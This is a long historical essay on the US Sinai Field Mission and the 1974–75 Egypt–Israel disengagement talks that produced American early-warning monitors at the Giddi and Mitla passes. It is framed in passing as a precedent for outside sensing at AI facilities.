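# The United States Sinai Field Mission and the Multinational Force and Observers: outside monitors between Egypt and Israel, and the case for outside sensing at AI facilities

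## Egypt, Israel and the Sinai before 1975

The United States Sinai Field Mission was a small civilian post that watched two desert passes between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. It began work in February 1976 with sensors and lookouts, stopped monitoring the passes in January 1980, and then sent out travelling inspectors until it closed in April 1982. The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), a body outside the United Nations, took over that month and still monitors the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel.

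Both missions were third-party monitors, meaning outsiders to a dispute who watch whether the parties keep an agreement and report what they see. Egypt and Israel were unlikely candidates for such monitoring. They had fought wars in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, with a long artillery and air war along the Suez Canal between the last two, and Israel trusted the United Nations hardly more than it trusted Egypt. People who now propose outside sensors at AI data centres have to explain why adversaries would let outsiders watch them, as Egypt and Israel did. In the Sinai, the terrain is a good part of the explanation.

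### The passes

The Sinai is a triangle of desert, about 300 km wide along the Mediterranean and 370 km long from the coast to its southern tip. The Suez Canal runs down its western edge, and Israel lies to the east. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), a study for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes a ridge some 800 metres high about 30 km from the canal. The Giddi Pass and the Mitla Pass cut through the ridge, each with a two-lane road. They are 15.5 and 18.6 miles (25 and 30 km) long respectively, according to the mission's official summary history, *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*. West of the ridge, the land drops to empty flats that are nearly ideal for tanks.

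As Vannoni explains, a mechanised unit needs a steady stream of supplies, and most of the vehicles that carry them have wheels and need a road or firm open ground. A commander might get some armour across the ridge elsewhere, but without fuel and shells he could not keep it fighting for long. So the passes, which caravans and armies had used for centuries, mattered more to a modern army than to an ancient one. They also made monitoring much easier, since a large attack on this front would probably have to pass through one of a few known places.

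### The UN force that Egypt sent home

After Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the United Nations created its first peacekeeping force, the United Nations Emergency Force (UNEF), to supervise the ceasefire and the invaders' withdrawal. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, refused to have foreign troops on Israeli soil, so UNEF was stationed only on the Egyptian side of the border.

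The United Nations Emergency Force relied on soldiers to watch and patrol the border. According to the United Nations history of the force, soldiers manned 72 observation posts by day along the 59 km armistice line at Gaza, each within sight of the next. At night, patrols of five to seven men walked the line an average of three times. The force used outposts, motor patrols and aircraft along the desert frontier further south. The border, previously among the most violent in the region, was quiet for ten years.

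On the evening of 16 May 1967 Egypt's military commander asked the force to withdraw its troops from the border posts. Egyptian soldiers moved up to the UN line while the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, was still asking Cairo what the message meant. By 18 May Egyptian soldiers were keeping UN troops out of the UN posts, and Egypt had formally asked for the whole force to leave. U Thant asked Israel whether the force could move to the Israeli side. Israel refused, and the withdrawal began the next day. Within days President Nasser of Egypt closed the Strait of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, and on 5 June war broke out. Fifteen UN soldiers waiting in Gaza for transport home died in the fighting.

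Critics blamed U Thant for complying so quickly. He replied in the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967) that no peacekeeping force can function without the host's consent, and that the Egyptian advance had ended this one's usefulness before the formal request reached him. He added that a force on both sides of the line might have continued to serve as a buffer. The American official history states that the withdrawal triggered the war. The United Nations history disputes that and treats the closing of the strait as the decisive step, which fits Israel's warning that it would regard a closure as a cause for war. But the two events are hard to separate, because a UN detachment had been watching the strait at Sharm el-Sheikh, and ships had passed freely while it was there.

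Whichever side of that argument is right, the force depended in practice on Egypt's consent alone, because Israel would not host it. Egypt could therefore dismiss the force when Israel most needed it. Israeli negotiators raised this weakness repeatedly in the 1970s.

### The October 1973 war

In June 1967 the Israeli army drove west through the Giddi and Mitla passes, took the whole Sinai Peninsula and stopped at the Suez Canal. It later set up an electronic listening station on the heights at the western end of the Giddi Pass to detect Egyptian preparations for an attack early.

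The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) concluded that Israel had deprived itself of advance notice of a ground attack by occupying the east bank of the Suez Canal. Holding the Sinai seemed to make Israel safer, but it meant that an Egyptian army no longer had to cross the desert before attacking, as it had before 1967. It could stay in its permanent positions until the last hour and then cross the canal. Egypt prepared for years in plain view and still misled observers. For instance, it built earth mounds overlooking the Israeli bank, which observers took for lookout posts until tanks and anti-tank missile teams appeared on top of them on the first day of the war. Evidence of an attack did mount in 1973, and the CIA attributed Israel's failure to react partly to overconfidence.

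Egypt and Syria attacked Israel shortly before 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973. About half of Israel's 293 tanks in the Sinai were out of action within 36 hours. The Egyptians then dug in near the canal. On 14 October their armour tried to break out eastwards, and the CIA received some reports of a plan to advance through the passes to a line beyond them. The attempt lasted one day, and Egypt reportedly lost 200 tanks. Israel was moving supplies and reinforcements to the front through the same passes. Vannoni mentions military historians who think that an early Egyptian capture of the passes would have changed the whole war. Such a capture was unlikely, however, if the CIA was right that Egypt had planned a limited offensive for political effect.

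On the night of 15 October Israeli troops crossed the canal in the other direction. By 24 October they had 15,000 to 20,000 men and about 500 tanks on the Egyptian side, and had cut off the city of Suez and Egypt's Third Army, which was still on the east bank. The UN Security Council had called for a ceasefire on 22 October, but the fighting continued. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt asked both superpowers to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. The Soviet Union agreed, the United States objected, and each briefly threatened military action. On 25 October the Council set up a second UN Emergency Force, UNEF II, with no soldiers from its permanent members, and the crisis passed.

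The war left an Egyptian army trapped and dependent on convoys that passed through Israeli lines. Israel, by Vannoni's account, had to keep about 100,000 troops in its pocket west of the canal, and with so many reservists away from work its economy ran at 70 per cent of capacity. On 11 November an Egyptian and an Israeli general signed a six-point agreement, usually called Kilometer 101, in a tent at the 101-kilometre marker on the Cairo–Suez road. The two countries had talked directly for the first time in 25 years. They confirmed the ceasefire, let non-military supplies through, exchanged prisoners and replaced Israeli checkpoints on the road with UN ones.

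They could not agree on one point, a return to the positions of 22 October, and Egypt broke off the talks on 29 November. The Egyptian general, Mohamed el-Gamasy, later counted 452 incidents between the ceasefire and the next agreement. The two sides even quarreled over the humanitarian clauses. In a January 1974 meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Egypt's foreign minister, Ismail Fahmi, pointed out that the text provided only for food, medicine and water for the city of Suez. Gamasy complained that the Israelis therefore would not let razors in, because they were not food.

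### Sinai I, January 1974

Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, broke the deadlock by flying back and forth between the two governments. The Egyptian and Israeli chiefs of staff signed the result, now known as Sinai I, at Kilometer 101 on 18 January 1974. Waldheim (1974), in *Letter dated 18 January 1974 from the Secretary-General*, passed the text to the Security Council. Israel gave up its pocket west of the canal and pulled back to an average of about 20 km east of it. The agreement laid three strips across the land between, each roughly 6 to 10 km wide:

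| Strip, from west to east | Who could be there |
|---|---|
| Suez Canal to line A | Egyptian forces, up to a fixed limit |
| Line A to line B | UNEF II only |
| Line B to line C | Israeli forces, up to the same limit |

The middle strip was the buffer zone, closed to both armies, and the strips on either side were limited-force zones. Line C ran along the western foot of the mountains, so Israel kept both passes and its listening station.

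The signed agreement does not include the limits. Sadat told Kissinger that he could hardly sign a document restricting Egyptian forces on Egyptian soil, so the two men agreed that Washington would propose the numbers in a letter to each side. That way, neither country would owe the other a promise about its own troops. "It's an American proposal," Sadat said, according to the Office of the Historian's record.

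Israel first wanted to limit Egypt to two or three battalions on the east bank, with no tanks. Gamasy calculated that this meant about 1,800 men for 180 km of front and remarked that Egypt would do better with police. Israel later raised its offer to 30 tanks, "and not one more", as its deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, told Kissinger that month. The final limit for each zone was 7,000 men and 30 tanks, plus artillery. Vannoni gives the artillery limit as 72 pieces, but the CIA's *Implications of New Disengagement Lines in the Sinai* (1975), written while the agreement was in force, gives it as 36. The CIA figure is probably right, since 72 was the limit in the next agreement, signed in September 1975, and Vannoni may have applied it to the earlier one by mistake.

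These ceilings applied to very little land. In early 1975, by the CIA's estimate, Israel kept only about 500 men in its limited zone, while Egypt had at least 90,000 just across the canal. The zones kept the two armies apart and made any build-up close to the line an identifiable breach.

Three forms of monitoring supported this. UNEF II, which had close to 7,000 soldiers in early 1974, occupied the buffer zone with checkpoints, observation posts and mobile patrols. UN military observers inspected the limited-force zones every week, and later every two weeks. Officers from both armies were attached to UNEF II. Vannoni notes that the UN used no monitoring technology and relied on its personnel to observe in person.

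The United States also promised to photograph the area from the air about once every ten days or two weeks and make the pictures available to both sides. It made this promise in a memorandum to Israel, which the Center for Israel Education's *Separation of Forces Agreement Between Israel and Egypt* reproduces. Vannoni describes the sharing as selective, with the UN given priority, so the two sides may not have been treated as equally as promised. Egypt and Israel also kept using their own aircraft and ground stations, and each could fly as far as its own line.

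The arrangement held, and UN officials reported a much more stable front, but Israel still worried about the UN monitors. It refused free movement to contingents from Ghana, Indonesia, Poland and Senegal because those countries had no diplomatic relations with it, so the UN had to station them in the buffer zone or on the Egyptian side. Israel also wanted a clause to prevent either party from sending the force home on its own, as Egypt had done in 1967. Fahmi objected that this belonged in a final settlement, and it stayed out of the text. As a substitute, the United States committed itself in the same memorandum to vote in the Security Council against any withdrawal of the force that lacked Israel's consent. Israel was thus already relying in 1974 on an American promise to make up for what it saw as the weakness of the UN.

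### Monitoring, verification and warning

A few terms from arms control help in describing what these watchers did, and what they could not do.

Monitoring is collecting information about whether a party is keeping an agreement. Verification is a government's judgment, based on that information, of whether the party is keeping it. A UN observer who counted Egyptian tanks east of the canal was monitoring, and the Israeli cabinet was verifying when it decided what the count meant. No observer could make that judgment for the cabinet, and a government can badly misjudge good evidence, as Israel's did in October 1973.

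The rules also have to be ones the monitor can check. During the January talks, Israel proposed to allow 155 mm guns in one belt of land and to keep the longer-range 175 mm guns further back. Kissinger doubted that anyone could tell the two apart in an aerial photograph. He told the Egyptians that such a rule would in practice leave artillery unrestricted, and Gamasy agreed.

National technical means are a state's own surveillance, whose results it need not share. Examples include Israel's Giddi station and the reconnaissance flights that each side made up to its own line. In cooperative monitoring, the parties agree on the equipment and have equal access to the information it collects. The American photographs partly fit this description, and the sensors that the Americans installed at the passes in 1976 fit it much more fully.

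Strategic early warning detects preparations for war deep in the other side's territory, such as divisions assembling or heavy radio traffic from headquarters. The Giddi station was meant to detect these signs from beyond the canal. Tactical early warning detects movement into a particular place. UN patrols provided some of it in the buffer zone under Sinai I. The American flights could not, because they took photographs only once every ten days. The photographs might show that a tank battalion had moved, but not in time to warn of the move.

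In 1974 the Israeli army held the passes, so nobody needed an outsider to give tactical warning there. Egypt wanted that army out. If the army withdrew, Israel would lose the high ground, the supply roads and its own lookouts, and would have to rely on others to warn it of approaching Egyptian columns.

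## How both sides came to accept American monitors, 1974 to 1975

Kissinger spent November and December 1974 finding out what Egypt and Israel each wanted from a second withdrawal. According to Vannoni, Kissinger collected proposals from each government, tested them on the other, and risked his own prestige on a deal only after he knew what the obstacles were. If Israel needed more persuading, he brought in the president.

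Egypt wanted the Israeli army to move east of the Giddi and Mitla passes and to leave the oil fields at Abu Rudeis and Ras Sudr. Sadat also wanted the agreement to look like another military disengagement, because he could not let other Arab states think he had made a separate peace. Israel wanted to keep the passes and the oil. Its main political aim was to split Egypt from Syria, so that the two could not attack together again as they had in October 1973. It therefore asked for a long-term agreement in which Egypt renounced belligerency, the legal state of war. Kissinger was convinced that Sadat would not sign that, and urged the Israelis to look for practical equivalents, such as an easing of the Arab economic boycott.

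Israel's new prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, told the newspaper *Haaretz* on 3 December that he wanted to separate Egypt from Syria and to delay negotiations until after the American elections of 1976. He said that if Israel could hold out for a few years against the pressure that came with the oil crisis, it would bargain from a stronger position. A planned visit to Cairo by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, fell through, and Egypt's relations with Moscow, which had armed it, reached a new low. Sadat had less time than Rabin because he now had to show that turning to Washington would get land back. In February 1975 the Shah of Iran made it easier for Israel to give up the Sinai oil fields by saying that Iran would supply it with oil if it did.

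### The failed shuttle of March 1975

In March Kissinger flew between the two governments for 16 days and came home without an agreement. Rabin would not leave the passes for anything less than an end to belligerency. Sadat would consider a promise not to use force, but for political reasons he would not go further. He also offered to renew the mandate of UNEF II for only one year, which did little to reassure Israel because the first UNEF had withdrawn at Egypt's request in 1967. The Center for Israel Education's *President Gerald Ford* lists withdrawal from the oil fields among the causes of the breakdown, so the Shah's offer had evidently not settled that question.

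The two sides were also deadlocked over the listening station at the western end of the Giddi Pass. Israel insisted on keeping it under any agreement. Sadat refused, even if the station were formally in a UN buffer zone. Israelis would still have been listening to Egypt from Egyptian soil after their army withdrew.

Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, explained that month why his government would not give way on the passes or the station. He said Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack, and the proposed agreement would leave it with six. Vannoni quotes these figures but does not explain how Peres arrived at them. The hours mattered partly because Israel relied on reservists, who needed time to assemble. Rabin told the Americans in June that Egypt had at least a million men in its forces without mobilising, while Israel could raise half a million at most, and only by a total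 mobilisation that would wreck its economy if it lasted.

Still, the argument was weaker than it sounded. More hours of warning would not have corrected the misjudgment of October 1973, and a further withdrawal would itself have added some warning time by putting more open desert between the armies. But Israel did stand to lose its own means of watching for an attack, and the ground on which it planned to fight if that watching failed.

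The new American president, Gerald Ford, blamed Israel for the breakdown and announced that he would reassess American policy in the Middle East.

### Sadat's offer at Salzburg

On 29 March Sadat announced that he would reopen the Suez Canal, closed since 1967, and extend the UN force's mandate by three months. Peres replied that Israel would make "significant concessions" if the canal did reopen. Sadat met Ford for the first time in Salzburg, Austria, on 1 and 2 June, a few days before the reopening.

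According to Vannoni, who draws on Ford's memoirs, Sadat still opposed an Israeli station at Giddi but said he might accept an American presence there. In the American minutes, published by the Office of the Historian, Sadat went much further. Kissinger had suggested that Israel might keep the station for two years while it built another. Sadat later said that Americans should man the monitoring stations. Ford asked whether the Soviets would agree, and Sadat answered that they had no voice in the matter. He then returned to the idea, calling it an important proposal. "Americans would be witnesses," he said, and it would be "a complete guarantee for the Israelis." The minutes are probably the better evidence, although Joseph Sisco, the State Department official who took part in the meeting, did not draft them until 1 July.

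Kissinger liked the idea at once. Earlier that spring, he had not supported a suggestion to put an American military contingent in the buffer zone. Now he thought the government could present Americans at the stations as an extension of the reconnaissance flights it already made for both sides, and that civilians could do the work. He said an American presence would be better for Israel than a three-year agreement, because it would involve the United States permanently. Ford thought the American public would accept it.

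They then discussed how to keep the offer from Rabin, who was due in Washington the following week. Kissinger wanted to avoid the impression that Egypt and the United States were colluding. He proposed to tell Rabin only that Sadat was willing to look at the question of the warning stations, and to present the actual idea about two weeks later. Sadat suggested that Ford could claim to have forced the change on him. Kissinger said, "The Israelis cannot yield to me; they can yield to President Ford."

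Sadat was less forthcoming about the UN force. Kissinger wanted a commitment of about three years. Sadat would give one in a letter, but his foreign minister, Fahmi, refused to have it in a Security Council resolution, where other Arab states would take it as a partial settlement. Kissinger also asked what would happen if the Soviet Union vetoed a renewal. Sadat replied that he could ask the countries with troops in the force to keep them there at Egypt's request. That would have got around a Soviet veto, but the force would have depended even more on Egypt's goodwill than the one Egypt had sent home in 1967.

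### Rabin in Washington

Rabin met Ford and Kissinger in the Oval Office on 11 June. According to the White House memorandum of the conversation, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ford opened by saying that Israel's inflexibility in March had left him disillusioned, disappointed and disturbed. He said he was leaning towards proposing an overall settlement with specific terms, which he would take to a peace conference in Geneva. He added that an interim agreement was still possible, but that the parties would have to reach it within two or three weeks.

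Rabin had reason to prefer the interim agreement, because an overall settlement would have raised Israel's borders with all its neighbours and the future of the Palestinians, and he thought the gap on those questions was too wide to close. But he also described the Sinai as three cards that Israel should save for a final peace: Sharm el-Sheikh at the southern tip, the oil fields, and the passes. By his figures, the oil fields supplied 60 per cent of Israel's oil (Vannoni puts the share at about half) and saved it $350 million to $400 million. He said that almost everything Israel had built in the Sinai depended on the passes, and that moving even one kilometre out of them would disrupt its defences for two or three years.

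He had no faith in outside monitors. He told Ford that international guarantees had "no meaning whatsoever" for Israel, and he listed the armistice commissions and UN missions that Israel had already tried. "The UN is no defense," he said later in the meeting. He did not ask for Americans either. Israel had never asked for a single American soldier to help defend it, and he thought dragging a major power into a local conflict would be a serious mistake. Ford and Kissinger followed the plan made at Salzburg and did not mention Sadat's offer.

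In public, Rabin kept to the position he had taken in March. *Rabin's View Interim accord 'complicated'* (1975), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press from the end of the visit, quotes him saying that Israel could not give up its defences in the passes if the state of war remained unchanged. His cabinet would not authorise further concessions.

The Israeli government nonetheless changed course in the second half of June. Vannoni thinks it concluded that it would get no more political concessions from Sadat and could not resist the United States indefinitely. According to another White House memorandum in the Ford Library, Ford told Israel's ambassador on 27 June that he had sent Sadat the plan Israel had submitted to Washington. Israel was now ready to pull back to the eastern slopes of the passes if it kept the higher ground above them. At Peres's urging, it also asked for American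 civilians to run early warning stations in the buffer zone, to make the zone a real barrier to surprise attack. The Americans would also serve as cover for Israel's continued use of the Giddi station. If Sadat objected, Israel would accept his having a similar station in the area.

*Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* says that Israel first proposed the American monitors and Egypt concurred, while the Salzburg minutes attribute the proposal to Sadat. The two accounts probably describe different proposals. Sadat seems to have meant for Americans to replace the Israelis at Giddi, while Peres wanted Americans in the passes as well as Israelis at Giddi. Peres's proposal may also have grown out of Sadat's, since Kissinger had meant to take Sadat's idea to the Israelis at about the time that Peres began to press for his own. Either way, each leader could tell his own critics that the American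 presence was a concession by the other side.

### The matching station and the August shuttle

Sadat accepted Israel's continued use of the Giddi station on condition that Egypt got its own station facing the Israeli lines. He also agreed to three annual renewals of the UN force's mandate, to ease the boycott of some companies that traded with Israel, and to tone down anti-Israel propaganda. He was willing to publish most of the terms. In July newspapers were already reporting that Washington might send Americans to the warning stations, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency dispatch *Rabin More Optimistic About Progress Toward Interim Accord*.

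Kissinger left for Israel on 20 August. The exact Israeli line, the amount of American aid, and the technical details of the American presence were still unsettled. Right-wing opposition parties in Israel received him with great hostility. The negotiators made quick progress on the Giddi station, and JTA's *Kissinger, Israelis Continue Talks* reported that Egypt had agreed to let Israelis operate it with Americans present. Israel's request for Americans at six other points in the passes was still unresolved. In the end the Americans built three manned watch stations. Israel agreed only at the last minute to withdraw its army completely from the Giddi Pass.

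The last session in Jerusalem ran from 9:30 p.m. on 31 August to 6 a.m. the next morning. It dealt more with American commitments to Israel on military relations, an assured oil supply, and consultation if Soviet forces intervened in the region than with the Sinai itself. The United States also provided $13 million to build and equip the Egyptian station. Egypt and Israel initialled the agreement, known as Sinai II, later on 1 September and signed it in Geneva on 4 September.

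Kissinger said that month that the United States had agreed to provide monitors at the request of both parties, and that "we were not particularly anxious to play this role." When a reporter asked about an alleged Defense Department report that satellites or aircraft could replace the monitors, he replied that the officials concerned had not shared that judgment with him or the president. The National Security Council, with the Pentagon taking part, had agreed unanimously to send technicians as "a last resort", according to JTA's *Kissinger Minimizes Soviet Objection to New Accord*.

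This is hard to square with Kissinger's reaction in June, when he called Sadat's idea novel and interesting. He was now speaking a few months after the fall of Saigon, while Congress was deciding whether to put up to 200 American civilians between two armies, so he had good reason to present the plan as a necessity. But his reluctance was partly real. Vannoni reports that Kissinger had misgivings by August, when the Americans had become an essential part of Israel's terms and the plan had grown from staffing existing stations to building new ones across the passes. Ford felt exposed too, and told the Saudi foreign minister, in a conversation published by the Office of the Historian, that he had taken "some personal risk" in agreeing to the request from Sadat and Rabin.

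### Israel's reasons

The usual explanation for Israel's choice is distrust of the United Nations, and Rabin's remarks in June support it. The mission's official history also traces the request for an American system to the memory of 1967, when UN peacekeepers left Sinai after Egypt demanded it. An American team would not leave just because Egypt told a UN Secretary-General that it should.

Israelis also doubted that the UN could do the work. In ADST's *Sinai Reader*, a collection of interviews with American diplomats, Owen Roberts recalls that both sides insisted the UN alone was not competent enough. Roberts became deputy director of the Sinai Field Mission in June 1976 and came to agree with them. The UN outposts he saw were widely scattered, mostly out of sight of each other, and useless at night. Because he arrived after the negotiations, his account is better evidence of the state of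 the UN force than of what the parties had said in 1975.

Distrust of the UN explains only part of the decision. Under Sinai II, Israel accepted UN troops throughout a buffer zone four times as large as the old one, and it wanted Americans only at the passes. Rabin had also dismissed international guarantees in general, not just those involving the UN. He had rejected foreign soldiers as a substitute for Israel's own defence, but under the August plan the Americans would only watch and report, and the Israeli army would still do any fighting.

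The chance to keep the Giddi station better explains why Israel accepted this particular arrangement. Israel had refused to give up the station in March and still had it in September. Sadat had rejected a UN label for the site, but he accepted Americans to check what went on there. Israel accepted a foreign presence it found acceptable in exchange for keeping a source of warning that it controlled itself.

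The American sensors could not make up Peres's missing six hours, because at the passes they would give only tactical warning. Roberts thought that warning of a military threat was "much too vital a concern to entrust to any third party", and that the agreement was sound because it let each side watch the other for itself. The Americans only checked that both were keeping the rules. Israel still saw some value in the American system. When American surveyors visited the passes in December 1975, the Israelis asked them to move the western sensor fields further west, towards Egypt, in return for the new Egyptian station. The Americans refused, because the agreement limited them to tactical warning at the passes.

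The wish to tie the United States to the agreement also played a part, as Kissinger had predicted. The United States made Israel many promises in September. In his letter to Rabin, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gerald Ford Administration*, Ford promised to ask Congress every year for military and economic aid. But Congress was careful not to endorse these promises. According to the House committee's report, quoted in an October 1975 memorandum in the Ford Library, approval of the early warning system did not imply approval of any other commitment, written or oral, on which Israel or Egypt might rely. The American monitors were thus the only part of the package that Congress had expressly approved, which may have made them more valuable to Israel than their number suggests.

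The aid and the oil explain Israel's withdrawal better than they explain the monitors. *Involvement in Sinai* (2016), an article on the law and politics of the agreement, describes the American assurances as inducements to accept painful concessions. That fits the all-night session in Jerusalem and Rabin's cards, since Israel was giving up most of its domestic oil and Washington guaranteed a replacement. Ford's threat to go to Geneva also pushed Israel toward withdrawal. But the United States could have paid Israel just as much to withdraw behind a UN force, so money does not explain why Israel asked for Americans at six more points.

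### Egypt's reasons

Sadat accepted the monitors mainly because accepting them would get the Israeli army out of the passes. At Salzburg he described the Americans as a guarantee for the Israelis and hardly mentioned any protection they might give Egypt. His one remark about witnesses suggests that he also saw some use in having outsiders report Israeli conduct. The minutes contain little sign that he distrusted the UN. He was willing to keep renewing its mandate, and Egypt, the host in 1967, was not the party left exposed when the UN departed.

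Sadat wanted an American presence for reasons that had little to do with monitoring. He told Ford that an interim agreement would be "a big blow to the USSR" and that he was heading for a confrontation with Moscow. He needed $1.5 billion, about half of it from Arab states, and he wanted to buy American arms. Kissinger aimed to request $500 million for Egypt in the 1976 budget. He warned Sadat that if Washington had to hold back Israel's aid to get an agreement, Egypt's aid would be held up too. Sadat therefore had a financial interest in terms that Israel could accept, including American monitors.

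But this still left Israelis on Egyptian land at Giddi, and Sadat needed the matching station to make that acceptable. A lone Israeli post in territory Israel had supposedly evacuated would have been even harder for him to defend at home than the force limits of 1974. With two stations at opposite ends of the same pass, and the same Americans checking both, he could present the arrangement as reciprocal. It also had a practical benefit for Egypt, which had no such post and now got one overlooking Israeli positions in the central Sinai, largely at American expense.

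Symmetry mattered much less to Israel. It already had a station, and it offered Egypt one to keep its own. In December it even treated the Egyptian station as a favour that called for something in return.

### American presence or American sensors

Both governments would accept only Americans in this role, though for different reasons. Ford wrote to congressional leaders in September 1975 that the parties had been able to agree to entrust the system "only to the United States", in a letter that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. He was pressing Congress to act quickly and had reason to put it strongly, but later accounts agree with him. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981) that both sides wanted an explicit American presence before they would sign. Clayton McManaway, who set up the mission from Washington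 as its acting director, also recalled that both sides "wanted an American presence between them".

The two sides asked for the presence of Americans, which helps to explain why the suggestion about satellites and aircraft went nowhere. The United States was already photographing the Sinai for both of them, and more photographs would not have put Americans between the armies, given Israel cover at Giddi, or given Egypt a neutral check on the Israelis there. Ford (1976) came close to saying this in a message to Congress, writing that the continuing presence of the system was in itself an important contribution to stability.

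The parties do not seem to have cared much about the number of Americans, but Congress wanted fewer. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), which covered the period until the permanent camp was completed in July 1976, found that the mission had met the terms set by the agreement and by Congress. With the construction finished, Ford reported a somewhat smaller staff. His successor, Jimmy Carter, kept looking for ways to replace people with better equipment. In April 1977, Carter (1977) told Congress that Egypt and Israel were still satisfied with the American role.

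## The written terms and who was allowed to serve, 1975 to 1976

Sinai II consisted of four documents: a basic agreement, an annex, a short "United States Proposal" that Kissinger signed, and a Protocol, dated 22 September 1975, in which Egyptian and Israeli officers at Geneva settled the details. Vannoni reprints all four. The American monitors' duties come from the Proposal. The United States prepared identical copies of it for Egypt and Israel to sign, so each government accepted the terms from Washington rather than from its enemy, as both had done with the force limits of 1974. The Proposal was also an integral part of the agreement, so neither side could properly dismiss the American monitors and keep the rest of the agreement.

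### The Proposal and the Protocol

The Proposal entrusted the whole early warning system to the United States, including the two surveillance stations that Egypt and Israel would each operate for strategic warning. Each station could have at most 250 technical and administrative staff, who could carry out only visual and electronic surveillance there. American civilians would operate three watch stations in the passes for tactical warning, supported by unmanned sensor fields. The Proposal specified three fields "at both ends of each Pass", but the two passes had four ends in total, and the Protocol corrected the number to four.

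At the surveillance stations, the Americans had to verify what kind of work went on and check everything that moved in or out. At the passes, they had to watch for armed forces other than the UN's. They had to immediately report to Egypt, Israel and the UN force any breach at the stations, any movement of such forces into the passes, and "any observed preparations" to move in. Under this wording, Washington had no right to withhold a report or show it to one side first.

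The duty to report preparations was harder to apply than the others because it required staff to guess at intentions. Roberts, the mission's deputy director, told ADST that his staff watched for signs of a build-up but would report only actual violations. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, however, lists preparations among the things the mission reported. If Roberts is right, the mission narrowed its own instructions. That may have been sensible, since a false report of an impending attack could have done more harm than a late one.

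The American planners also had to decide who in each government would receive the reports. They wanted their communication lines to end at the two surveillance stations, where Egyptian and Israeli operators could pass messages on in their own languages. Both governments insisted on direct links to their defence ministries, and the UN wanted one to its own headquarters, so that everyone would receive an alert at the same time. The Americans agreed after considerable discussion.

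The United States could assign at most 200 people to the system, all of them civilians. They could keep small arms to protect themselves and move freely within the area of the system. Local criminal, civil, tax and customs law did not apply to them. The Americans stayed within the limit except for about six weeks in May and June 1976, when they needed extra construction workers.

The Protocol turned the general terms for the surveillance stations into limits an inspector could check. Each station could have 15 administrative vehicles, two or three engineering machines and some fire-fighting and maintenance equipment. The staff could have nothing heavier than light machine guns and hand grenades. Convoys had to give the UN an hour's notice and travel by daylight, except to fetch a doctor or evacuate the sick. A repair crew for a water pipe or a communications cable needed four hours' notice.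 The Americans could count the trucks at the gate, but the Protocol did not limit the listening equipment or its range. Each side could bring in whatever its station needed to function properly.

### How the monitors could leave

Israel wanted no repeat of 1967. Under the Proposal, the United States promised to stay for as long as the agreement lasted, unless it concluded that its people were in danger or that their role was no longer necessary. In the second case, it had to tell both governments in advance so that they could make other arrangements. It would treat a request to end the role as conclusive only if both governments made it.

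On paper, this removed the weakness of 1967, because Egypt could not dismiss the monitors. But Washington alone would judge whether its people were in danger, and it could withdraw them for that reason without giving anyone advance notice. Congress then went further and required their immediate removal if fighting broke out between Egypt and Israel. An Egyptian attack would therefore force the monitors to leave, and in principle a lesser threat might have done so too. This was probably tolerable for Israel, because the Americans were there to report the start of an attack and would have done most of that job by the time they had to leave.

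The mission's evacuation plan of July 1976 allowed the president, Congress or a group of senior officials in Washington to order everyone out. The director in the field could also give the order if a threat was imminent. By April 1977 the staff could assemble and leave about 40 minutes after an order.

### Who watched what

The Americans at the passes did only part of the monitoring under Sinai II:

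| Who watched | What they watched | Who received the results |
|---|---|---|
| UNEF II | Entry to the buffer zone, and troops and weapons in the limited-force zones | Egypt and Israel |
| Sinai Field Mission | The two passes and the two surveillance stations | Egypt, Israel and the UN |
| American reconnaissance aircraft | The buffer zone and both limited-force zones, every 7 to 10 days | Egypt, Israel and the UN |
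| Egypt and Israel, separately | Each other, from the surveillance stations and from aircraft | Only the side that collected them |

The UN force did by far the largest share of the work. By Vannoni's account it grew slightly, to 4,200 soldiers, with 124 observers. It still inspected the limited-force zones every two weeks, and had to do so within 24 hours if either side asked. The limit for each zone was now 8,000 men, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces. The force also kept soldiers out of the strip of oil fields along the Gulf of Suez, where Egypt was allowed 700 civilian police.

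The UN also handled any task that required force. The Americans reported any intruders they saw, and UN soldiers went to stop them. At the surveillance stations, the UN and the Americans handed convoys over to each other at the fence. UN soldiers escorted each Egyptian or Israeli convoy from the edge of the buffer zone to the station, where American civilians checked it. The Protocol barred the UN soldiers from going inside.

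Each side could also fly seven reconnaissance missions a week along the middle line of the buffer zone. The aircraft had to stay above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) and fly straight, alone or in pairs. The two air forces flew on alternate days, changing over at noon with a half-hour gap, and had to give the UN six hours' notice. The Proposal did not require the Americans to check that the two sides followed these rules. Roberts recalled that the drafters had not thought about this in much detail, and that the monitors had to work out the procedures themselves.

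Complaints went to the Joint Commission, in which Egyptian and Israeli representatives met in the buffer zone under the UN's chief coordinator, the Finnish general Ensio Siilasvuo. Either side could call a special meeting within 24 hours. The commission had no power to rule that one side was at fault. Under the Protocol, the parties were only to consider problems "in order to reach agreement". The two governments therefore judged compliance themselves, and the commission could settle a dispute only if both wanted to settle it.

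### Congress's conditions

The White House began to sound out members of Congress before Kissinger left for his August shuttle. Their replies, dated 13 August, are in the White House's *Middle East* (1975), a folder of staff papers. Senator Robert Byrd said this was how the country had got involved in Vietnam. Senator Robert Griffin asked why the UN could not do the job, though he thought the idea worth a try if an agreement was impossible without it. Others expected Congress to accept a small number of civilians. Talking points in the same folder, written during the negotiations, promised that the Americans would be civilians, that there would be as few as possible, and that they would carry only personal weapons and stay inside the UN buffer zone. Congress therefore probably influenced several of the Proposal's limits as much as Egypt or Israel did.

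Israel would not begin to carry out the agreement until Congress had approved the American role, and the first step was due on 5 October. Ford asked Congress to decide by 3 October, but it missed that date. The House of Representatives approved the role on 8 October by 341 votes to 69, the Senate followed by 70 to 18, and Ford signed the resolution on 13 October.

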